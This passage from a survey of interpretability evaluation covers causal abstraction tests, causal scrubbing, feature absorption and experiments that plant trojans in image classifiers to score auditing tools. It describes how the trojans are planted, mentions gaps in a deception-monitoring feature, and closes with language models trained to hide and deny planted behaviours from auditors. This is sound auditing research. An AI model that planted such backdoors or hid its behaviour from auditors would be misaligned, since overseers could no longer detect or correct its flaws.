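One method applies causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. A researcher writes the explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate values and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each value. The explanation passes if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

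Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the proposed explanation is that it computes $x + y$, stores the result at a location $L$, and then adds $z$. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). To test the explanation, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at $L$, and paste them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If $L$ holds $x + y$, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If nothing later in the network used $L$, the output would still be 6.

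Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The base input $b$ receives the activations, and the source input $s$ supplies them. Write $A(b, s)$ for the output that the algorithm gives after the swap and $N(b, s)$ for the output that the network gives. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X} \mathbb{1}\big[A(b,s) = N(b,s)\big]$$

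Here $X$ is the set of inputs, and the indicator is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. For large sets, researchers sample pairs at random.

A network can answer every question correctly and still score below 100% on a test of whether its internals match a proposed explanation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes $u = 0.45p + 0.05q$ and $v = 0.05p + 0.5q$, and answers "true" if $u + v$ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that $u$ stands for $p$, $v$ stands for $q$, and the network checks whether both are 1.

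Suppose we copy $u$ from the run on $p = 1$, $q = 0$, where it is 0.45, into the run on $p = 0$, $q = 1$, where $v$ is 0.5. According to the explanation, the network now has a 1 for each input and should output "true". But $u + v$ is 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, so it outputs "false". With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two values to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the explanation's prediction on six of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. The explanation fails because $u$ and $v$ each carry a little of the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only with those small amounts included. One further training step on such a swap raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's output on any of the four inputs.

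In larger networks, a single quantity is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations and swaps values along the new axes. The method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that the swaps change the network's output as the explanation predicts. The researcher then tests the explanation with the same kind of swap on new pairs of inputs. This is reasonable as long as the rotation only finds what is already in the network.

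### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses swaps that should not change the output. If $L$ depends only on $x + y$, all inputs whose first two numbers add up to 3 should have interchangeable activations at $L$. A tester can take the activations from (0, 3, 8) or (2, 1, 7), paste them into the run on (1, 2, 3), and expect the output to stay at 6. For parts of the network that are irrelevant according to the explanation, the activations can come from any input. The tester makes many random replacements like these and measures how much the network's performance falls.

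Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between some explanations that describe different steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which a network stores $1/x$ for a positive number $x$, while the explanation says that it stores $x$. Scrubbing replaces the stored number only with numbers from inputs that have the same $x$, and therefore the same $1/x$. The stored number stays the same, so the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. It also gets a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, because that measure depends only on final outputs. The mistake is acceptable to someone who only wants to know which information the network uses, but not to someone who wants to edit the network, since doubling the stored number would halve $x$.

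### Checking each step and each chain of steps

To catch such errors, Palumbo and colleagues also compare intermediate results. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of components. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after component $i$ into the explanation's symbols, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Each of their four main axioms requires a kind of agreement to hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

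| | One component at a time | Every component up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation's intermediate result matches the network's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's final output stays the same when the explanation's result replaces its own | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Write $t_{\le i}$ for the network's first $i$ components, $h_i$ for step $i$ of the explanation, and $h_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ steps. Component equivalence and prefix equivalence are then

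$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

These axioms come from reasoning about what an explanation should be, but analysts have to check them by experiment. One proof can't settle them for a whole class of networks, as it can for completeness. An analyst has to estimate $\epsilon$ separately for each explanation, network and input distribution, by running test inputs and counting mismatches.

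The two formulas differ in the input to step $i$ of the explanation. The component test uses the network's own previous result, translated into symbols, while the prefix test uses the output of the explanation's earlier steps, including their mistakes. If every step is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee only that a chain of $i$ steps is wrong on at most $i\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the chain could be wrong on up to 10% of inputs after ten steps, and after 100 steps the bound guarantees nothing. Even if errors at different steps were independent, the chain would be guaranteed to be right on only about 37% of inputs after 100 steps. For replaceability, they can't derive even the weaker bound without strong extra assumptions.

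Their main case study is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which they trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula of ten clauses about at most five true-or-false variables. A clause consists of two conditions, at least one of which must hold, as in "$x_0$ is true or $x_2$ is false". The network predicts whether any assignment of truth values satisfies all ten clauses, and it is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

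According to their explanation, the network first parses the formula into clauses. Then 34 neurons evaluate the formula under various assignments, out of only 32 possible ones. Finally, the output layer returns "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

The parsing step matched the network on every test formula when "A or B" and "B or A" counted as the same clause, which puts $\epsilon$ below 0.00004 with 95% confidence. If the order has to match, $\epsilon$ rises to 0.849. Ignoring order makes sense in logic, but it means the analyst decides what counts as a match.

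For the evaluation step, the researchers compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active when any of a few assignments satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which allow for exceptions. The simpler description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, and the decision trees on up to 18%. But when the researchers replaced the network's own result with the explanation's, the simpler description changed the final answer on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. A test based only on final outputs would therefore have ranked the less accurate description of the neurons higher.

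Those low figures for the final answer also depended on a choice in the translation. The researchers count a neuron as active above 0.5 but translate "active" back into the number 2. Without this boost, the simple version changed the answer on about 13% of formulas and the trees on about 25%. The real network sometimes needs moderate activity in several neurons at once, which a yes-or-no explanation leaves out.

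To show why the prefix axioms are needed, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses in their own explanation with random ones. The table gives $\epsilon$ before and after the replacement, using the decision trees.

| Test | Parsing | Evaluation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | 0.00004 → 0.0942 | 0.182 → 0.182 | 0.0043 → 0.0043 |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.00004 → 0.0955 | 0.182 → 0.212 | 0.0128 → 0.0315 |

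A formula has ten clauses, so a 1% error rate per clause causes at least one error in nearly 10% of formulas. The component test detects these errors at the parsing step but not at later steps. The prefix test shows that they reach the final answer, but on only about 3% of formulas. Many earlier mistakes make no difference because the last step only checks whether any neuron is active. The 3% figure could not have been worked out from the component results alone.

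The researchers also checked an existing explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the explanation, the network turns the numbers into sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. The intermediate results are continuous, so the analyst has to decide when two of them count as equal. When the researchers treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched the network perfectly. When they rounded values to one decimal place, the second step of the explanation failed on every input. The explanation seems to capture what matters for the answer, but not the exact numbers inside the network.

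Palumbo and colleagues believe that their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, if two parts of a network compute the same thing, a bad explanation of one part may satisfy the axioms because the other part still supplies the right value. To rule this out, an analyst would have to replace several parts at once, in many combinations. The researchers sketch an axiom that requires this, but nobody can yet check it efficiently.

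### When the translation does the work

All of these tests depend on a translation between the network and the explanation, and the translation itself can do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. For example, the network that adds three numbers might keep $x$, $y$ and $z$ separate and add them all at the end, without ever storing $x + y$. We can still recode its internal state $(x, y, z)$ as $(x + y, y, z)$, which loses no information. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 2, 3), and (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, 5, 6). Replacing the first number of the first recoded state with that of the second gives (9, 2, 3), which decodes to (7, 2, 3). The network adds these up and outputs 12, as the false explanation that it stores $x + y$ predicts. A recoding with $y + z$ would equally support the explanation that it stores $y + z$.

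*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. If the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs always produce different activations, each layer can be set to produce any output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Under these conditions, a layer's activations identify the input completely, so a translation can read off any value that the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

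Their experiments suggest that this could happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm picks the name based on the order in which the names appear. With a small neural network as the translation, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. Simple linear translations gave more sensible results. On the largest model, which had 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance.

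Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because some networks probably do store information non-linearly. An analyst who allows only linear translations may miss that information, but if more flexible translations are allowed, almost any explanation can pass. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms have the same weakness. They can distinguish a stored $x$ from a stored $1/x$ if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ must be linear, but not if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ can be any functions, because the translation can then take the reciprocal.

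### Can restrictions on the translation solve the problem?

The recoding of $(x, y, z)$ above shows that a linear translation can still be unfaithful. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether it adds two-digit numbers by storing a carry, the 1 that passes to the tens column when the units add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If the model stores the carry, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

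Searches limited to rotations had not found such a carry. When Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear map, swaps worked well. They argue that the map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activations. Sums with a carry are separated from sums without one along the first direction, and pushing the activations along the second changes the answer by ten. Because the map reads from the first and writes to the second, the model appears to store a carry even if it never connects the two directions.

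To check whether the model needed these directions, they removed both from its activations. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't quite prove that the model ignores the directions. But it is good evidence against the plausible explanation that the model stores the carry. With the same technique, they could also make another model, Pythia 1B, appear to choose a plural verb when the subject is a woman, a rule nobody would expect a model of English to follow.

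*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each value. As a safeguard, an analyst can require each value to have its own, non-overlapping set of activations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends doing this, penalizing maps that assume away causal influences, and running tests that change several values at once. It says these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

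Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond differently in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the proof and keep the permissive definition. They compare the proof to an old argument in philosophy that, with a liberal enough mapping, a physical system can count as running almost any program. On their view, a network that passes does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives real control over the network. In the addition example, the swap does produce 12. But they think a good explanation must do more. In particular, it should predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

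The translations in the 2025 experiments seem to fail this demanding standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The near-perfect scores had come from new sentences with familiar names. The test therefore has to include inputs on which a real mechanism and a memorised translation would give different results, not just held-out examples of the same kind as the training data.

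In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They complain that an intervention on a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Requirements like these bring the formal approach closer to task tests, because researchers can check a prediction about new inputs by running the network.

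### Phrases and the words in them

An explanation may also have to fit together across levels of detail. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin et al., 2019) sets out two requirements for attributions that score phrases as well as words. Non-additivity means a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means the score should not depend on the words around the phrase.

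Suppose a classifier gives the review "a not bad film" a 0.7 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.1 with "not" blanked out, 0.4 with "bad" blanked out, and 0.5 with both blanked out. Relative to that 0.5, "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4, but the phrase "not bad" raises it by 0.2. An explanation that lists all three effects shows that the classifier handles the negation correctly. Adding up the effects of the two words would give −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

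Shapley values avoid the wrong total because they have to add up to 0.2, but they assign 0.25 to "not" and −0.05 to "bad". A reader might conclude that the classifier treats "not" as praise and that "bad" has little effect. Completeness is a sensible requirement for dividing credit, but the division hides how the words combine.

Context independence deals with a different distortion. In "a wonderful, not bad film", the probability may already be close to 1 without the phrase, so removing "not bad" would hardly change it. Jin and colleagues therefore average over other words that could plausibly stand nearby:

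$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[F(c, p) - F(c, \text{blank})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $c$ is a random choice of neighbouring words, and $F$ is the model's output. The average describes what the phrase usually does. This is useful for learning how a model handles negation, but less useful to an auditor explaining one strange prediction, because the odd behaviour may occur only next to particular words. The average also depends on which neighbours count as plausible, much as a Shapley value depends on how one fills in absent features.

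### General and specific features

Similar expectations apply to the features of a sparse autoencoder. If one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", the general feature should be active whenever the specific one is. Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that this often fails. A feature that seems to track words starting with S can be inactive on a few of them, while a more specific feature represents the first letter instead. They call this "feature absorption".

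This happens because training rewards reconstructing the activations accurately from as few active features as possible. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{t}$, both of length 1. Its activation is $\mathbf{s}$ for "sand" and $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ for "short". A dictionary with the features $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ needs both to reconstruct "short", while a dictionary with $\mathbf{s}$ and the combined feature $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ needs only the combined one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

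Checking how faithfully the dictionary reproduces the model's activations wouldn't reveal this failure, since the reconstruction is perfect. The failure could be serious for an auditor. Someone monitoring a general deception feature, for example, would miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features, and the general feature's behaviour on other inputs wouldn't reveal the gap.

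Nested dictionaries are designed to remove the incentive for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require the small one to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the small dictionary has room only for $\mathbf{s}$, it can't use a specialised feature to represent "short". Leaving $\mathbf{s}$ inactive on that word would give a squared error of 2, while activating it reduces the error to 1. They report much less absorption but somewhat less accurate reconstruction.

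But the small dictionary can reduce its total error further by tilting its one feature from $\mathbf{s}$ towards $\mathbf{t}$, because this lowers the error on "short" by more than it raises the error on "sand". The feature then no longer represents only "starts with S", a problem that Chanin and colleagues later named feature hedging. A nested dictionary may therefore restore the expected hierarchy while making the general features less exact.

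## The case for testing on tasks: finding flaws planted in image classifiers

The requirements in the last two sections concern a tool or its explanations. People who prefer task tests start from the job an engineer wants the tool to do. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) focus on debugging. A test set already shows how a network handles the kinds of images in the set. Interpretability tools could also warn of failures on images that nobody thought to include, but Casper and colleagues knew of few cases in which a tool had exposed a previously unknown bug. They therefore hid bugs in a network and measured whether tools helped people find them.

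They also want tools to be more useful than the alternatives. If an engineer can learn as much by looking through the network's mistakes, a heatmap adds nothing, however sound the theory behind it. Unlike a proof about the method, a task test can include that comparison.

Testers can also tell a faulty tool from a faulty model for the planted behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues had found no experiment that could do this.

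### How to plant a flaw

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever it sees a particular trigger. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images and training the network for two more passes over the data.

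| Type of trojan | Example | Change to the training data | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | Paste the patch into 1 in 3,000 images and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes any photograph "ice cream" | Redraw 1 in 3,000 images in the style and change the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene makes any photograph a "cicada" | Change the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, all of which already contain the object | 31–43% |

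The patches were 64 pixels wide, in 224-by-224-pixel images. The researchers varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network would learn the picture on the patch and not just its sharp border. For the natural-feature trojans, a separate detector found the photographs that contained a fork.

Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one kind of image. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should have no effect on other objects. To teach the network to respond only to the combination, the researchers balanced every starred wallet with a starred image of something else, which kept its correct label.

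A network may not learn the flaws that testers try to plant, so they have to check. Casper and colleagues added the triggers to images outside the training set and counted the wrong answers, which gave the percentages in the table. The network's accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would have given little sign of the 12 serious faults.

Adebayo and colleagues write their version of this check, the spurious score, as a formula:

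$$\Pr\big[f(c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the classifier gives image $x$, $c$ adds the artefact, and $j$ is the class that came with the artefact in training. The condition $f(x) \neq j$ excludes images already in class $j$, which would probably stay there even if the tag had no effect. Suppose a classifier puts 200 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty. The score is 0.9, so the classifier counts as flawed.

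The thresholds of 0.85 for flawed classifiers and 0.1 for normal ones make the comparison clean, but they exclude every classifier that relies moderately on an artefact. All four natural-feature trojans would fall between the thresholds, if we treat the two measures as equivalent. Casper and colleagues consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic of the three types, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

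### Heatmaps of images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues first tested attribution methods on an easy task. They took 100 images with a patch in plain view and checked whether the heatmap marked the patch. They tried 16 methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and versions of SHAP, on two networks, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and a map of the patch's true location. For comparison, they scored an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

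Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients was not among them. Occlusion tends to miss very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

The scoring was a little harsh. A heatmap that marked only the smiley's eyes and mouth would show an engineer what was wrong, but it would correlate poorly with a map of the whole patch. Still, the edge detector, which used no information about the network, was scored the same way, so the harsh scoring hardly excuses the methods that did worse.

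Adebayo and colleagues' results also suggest that heatmaps partly reflect the picture itself. On a dog-breed recognition task, the similarity between plain gradient heatmaps of tagged images and the ideal map of the tag was 0.71 for flawed classifiers and 0.76 for normal ones. With integrated gradients, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77, so with either method an engineer would have seen a bright tag whether or not the classifier was flawed. Integrated gradients did separate the two on the bone-age X-rays, with 0.67 for flawed classifiers and 0.46 for normal ones, so even how useful a heatmap is for confirming a suspicion depends on the task.

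### Confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unknown one

An engineer who suspects nothing may look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues designed three measures to distinguish this case from the easier one of confirming a suspicion. The table gives their results for the tag on bone-age X-rays. A value of 1 means the heatmaps are identical.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | A good tool scores | Four attribution methods |
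|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Flawed classifier on tagged images, against the ideal map | High | 0.65–0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Flawed and normal classifiers, both on untagged images | Low | 0.35–0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |
| False alarm | Flawed and normal classifiers, both on tagged images | Low | 0.51–0.68 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network, scored 0.75 for cause for concern. Of the four methods, it was the best at marking a known tag, with 0.81, and the worst for false alarms, with 0.68. Someone who chose a tool by how well it confirms a known flaw would therefore have picked the one least likely to hint at an unknown flaw.

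The low scores of the other three methods are only limited evidence that these methods can expose the flaw. Two normal classifiers that start training from different random numbers might also produce rather different heatmaps, so a low score doesn't show that the flaw caused the difference. It also doesn't show that a person could recognise the difference as a sign of trouble.

Other kinds of tools had similar trouble. TCAV revealed the tag when the researchers included it among the concepts to test. When they ranked only ordinary clinical concepts, they could not statistically distinguish the rankings for flawed classifiers from those for normal ones. Another tool ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. For flawed classifiers, more of the top-ranked images had the tag, but the engineer had to start from a tagged image to see this.

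An engineer with access to the training data might simply notice that all the pre-puberty X-rays have a tag. This objection is less convincing for the blurred background, which most people would overlook. The attribution methods and TCAV did badly on the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

In the study with 200 participants, only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected flawed classifiers. About half of all participants had trained a machine learning model before. The ratings for normal classifiers change how to interpret this result. The table gives the median ratings, with 5 as the most favourable.

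| What participants saw | No warning: normal / flawed | Warning: normal / flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

With TCAV, the medians for normal and flawed classifiers differed by one point, with or without the warning. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of both kinds of classifier without helping them tell the two apart. Heatmaps also produced a one-point gap, even without the warning. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide real differences.

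### The reply: information that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* replaced the human judge with a program. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a second network to predict from an explanation whether it came from a flawed classifier. They trained this detector on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The score is the detector's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

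The detector could not succeed by recognising the quirks of one network, because there were many classifiers of each kind. It was right for 72–83% of integrated gradients heatmaps on a dataset of flat shapes, depending on the artefact, and for 99–100% on a dataset of three-dimensional scenes. On the scenes, it did almost as well with images that had no artefact and belonged to classes never paired with the artefact in training. The researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

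They also criticised Adebayo and colleagues' measures. They made one set of artificial heatmaps that marked exactly the right pixels and another that was pure noise. Under known spurious signal detection, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The new score separated them much better, at 0.823 and 0.512. The similarity measure's failure to separate them clearly is a serious problem on these toy images. It may matter less for the X-rays, because Adebayo and colleagues reported similarities near zero for random images. The difference presumably comes from details such as how each team scaled its images.

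The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured how well people and simple comparisons could detect an artefact that wasn't known in advance. The EDS detector was trained on heatmaps from 70 classifiers with the same artefact it had to find, all labelled as flawed. An engineer with one suspicious classifier has no such collection, and could build one only after guessing what the flaw might be. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the flaw, but extracting it required knowledge that the engineer lacks. A stricter test would train the detector on one artefact, such as squares, and test it on another, such as stripes.

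The detector may also have picked up a general trace of training on altered data. For example, adding noise to every image of one class might change how a network processes all images. A tool that detected such a trace could warn the engineer of a problem, but the engineer would still have to find out what it was.

### Searching for the trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis tools start from an output, such as "bullfrog", and construct pictures that make the network produce it, so they don't need an image that contains the trigger. If the network has a smiley trojan, something like a smiley may appear in the pictures.

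Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods of this kind and two of their own. Some adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Another, called robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal settings of an image generator to produce a patch that fools the network. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, makes such patches and then searches real photographs for ones that produce similar activations in the network.

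The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each of the 12 trojans, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought people above 50% correct, and none was generally successful on the style trojans. The group that saw all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

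Pictures of the internal neurons most strongly linked to the target class were less useful than pictures of the output neuron for that class. Casper and colleagues think that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show irrelevant features.

The best methods clearly helped, but the task was easier than real debugging. People only had to recognise a blurry smiley among eight candidates. The tools were also given the right class, whereas an auditor would have to suspect "bullfrog" out of 1,000 classes and then identify the trigger without a list of options.

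A later contest with entries from outside teams, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), came closer to this. One team beat the previous record of 49% on the multiple-choice test. Entrants also had to guess the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

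| Entry | How it searches | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Finds real photographs that resemble synthetic triggers | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Constructs varied images that the network assigns to the class | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Constructs a trigger, describes it in words, and redraws it with an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Lists words that affect the class more in this network than in a clean one | 4 of 4 |
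| RFLA-Gen2 | Generates patches and looks for confusions that a clean network does not share | 4 of 4 |

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to prove that this was the reason, but the other entries' wrong guesses make it plausible. SNAFUE's user guessed that a barrel triggered "drum" and that boxing gloves triggered "punching bag". A clean network may well make those associations too, and comparing the two networks removes them. A company that has retrained a model often still has the earlier version for comparison, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model.

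### Work since 2025

The networks in these experiments were mostly designs from the mid-2010s, and the results are weak evidence of how well today's best tools work. Newer studies still use planted flaws, but software does more of the searching.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used an AI agent for the whole investigation. The agent guesses what a classifier relies on, then generates and edits images to test the guess. It then checks whether its conclusion predicts the classifier's scores on new images, and starts again if it doesn't. The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions.

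Ten more models each depended on two attributes. When a model required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. But it identified both in only 20% of cases when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. This is worrying in an auditor, because fixing the first fault would leave the second in place. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would probably do better.

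Li and colleagues planted these flaws by combining a working object detector with a second program that lowers the score when the attribute is missing, rather than by training a network to have them. This gives them precise control over the flaw, but no single network has learned it, so the benchmark is better suited to black-box tools than to white-box ones. The agent also did worse on flaws that contradict common associations, such as a glasses detector that favors younger wearers. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations limit which explanations it considers. If so, it will do worst on the flaws that people are also least likely to suspect.

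The agent also found dependencies that nobody had planted. For example, the widely used image model CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings can't be checked against a known answer, but the models' scores rose and fell with the backgrounds as expected from the agent's descriptions.

Another approach is to trace a mistake back to the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch in the training photographs, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An ordinary heatmap of such a mistake cannot show the patch, because it isn't in the image. Attributing the mistake to the pixels of influential training images highlighted the patch. An engineer could use this method without already suspecting the patch,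 as long as they had noticed the mistake.

Some of the hidden information that EDS detected may be usable too. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, test whether a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans relies on signs of the patient's sex, which clinicians generally can't see in a scan. They train one model to predict sex and another to diagnose the disease from data balanced by sex. They then use heatmaps from the whole dataset to rank regions of the scan by their importance to each model. If the audited model's ranking follows the sex predictor's in ways that the balanced model's does not, the audited model has probably learned the shortcut. This method can confirm a suspicion that nobody could check by eye, but the auditor must already suspect sex and have it recorded for each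 patient.

Tools that don't require the auditor to name a suspected flaw in advance have had mixed results. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of many images into clusters, so an unusual strategy may form its own cluster. It once revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on datasets with planted shortcuts. It performed poorly on complex features and when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. A strong shortcut leaves few such images, so the tool had difficulty in the cases where an auditor would most need it.

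*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search differently, by looking for concepts that a network relies on to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The method doesn't require anyone to inspect heatmaps, but it does need data without the bias, which may be difficult to supply if nobody knows what the bias is.

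Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might also help, because their dictionaries contain features that nobody specified in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They find SAEs promising when the spurious feature is simple, but report that SAEs often fail on data unlike the training data.

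A task test can also use a model's natural errors, if someone knows the right answers. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals in California and Vietnam, where panels of radiologists had agreed on the diagnoses. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped identify wrong diagnoses. This measure added almost nothing to the network's own confidence, improving detection by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

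For one of the networks, the relation changed direction. At the NIH, heatmaps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common for wrong findings after adjusting for confidence, but in Vietnam they were more common for correct ones. In Vietnam, 57% of that network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50%. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarising a heatmap and did not involve human readers, so a radiologist might notice something that their measure missed. But every prediction already comes with a confidence score, so a heatmap is worth an engineer's time only if it improves on that score.

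## Testing auditing tools on language models with hidden behaviours

A flaw planted in an image classifier has a visible trigger, such as a tag or a smiley, whereas one planted in a language model is usually a tendency, which may appear only in certain conversations. An auditor can also ask a language model about its behaviour. If the model answers honestly, the test is too easy, so researchers who plant these flaws usually also train the model to deny them.

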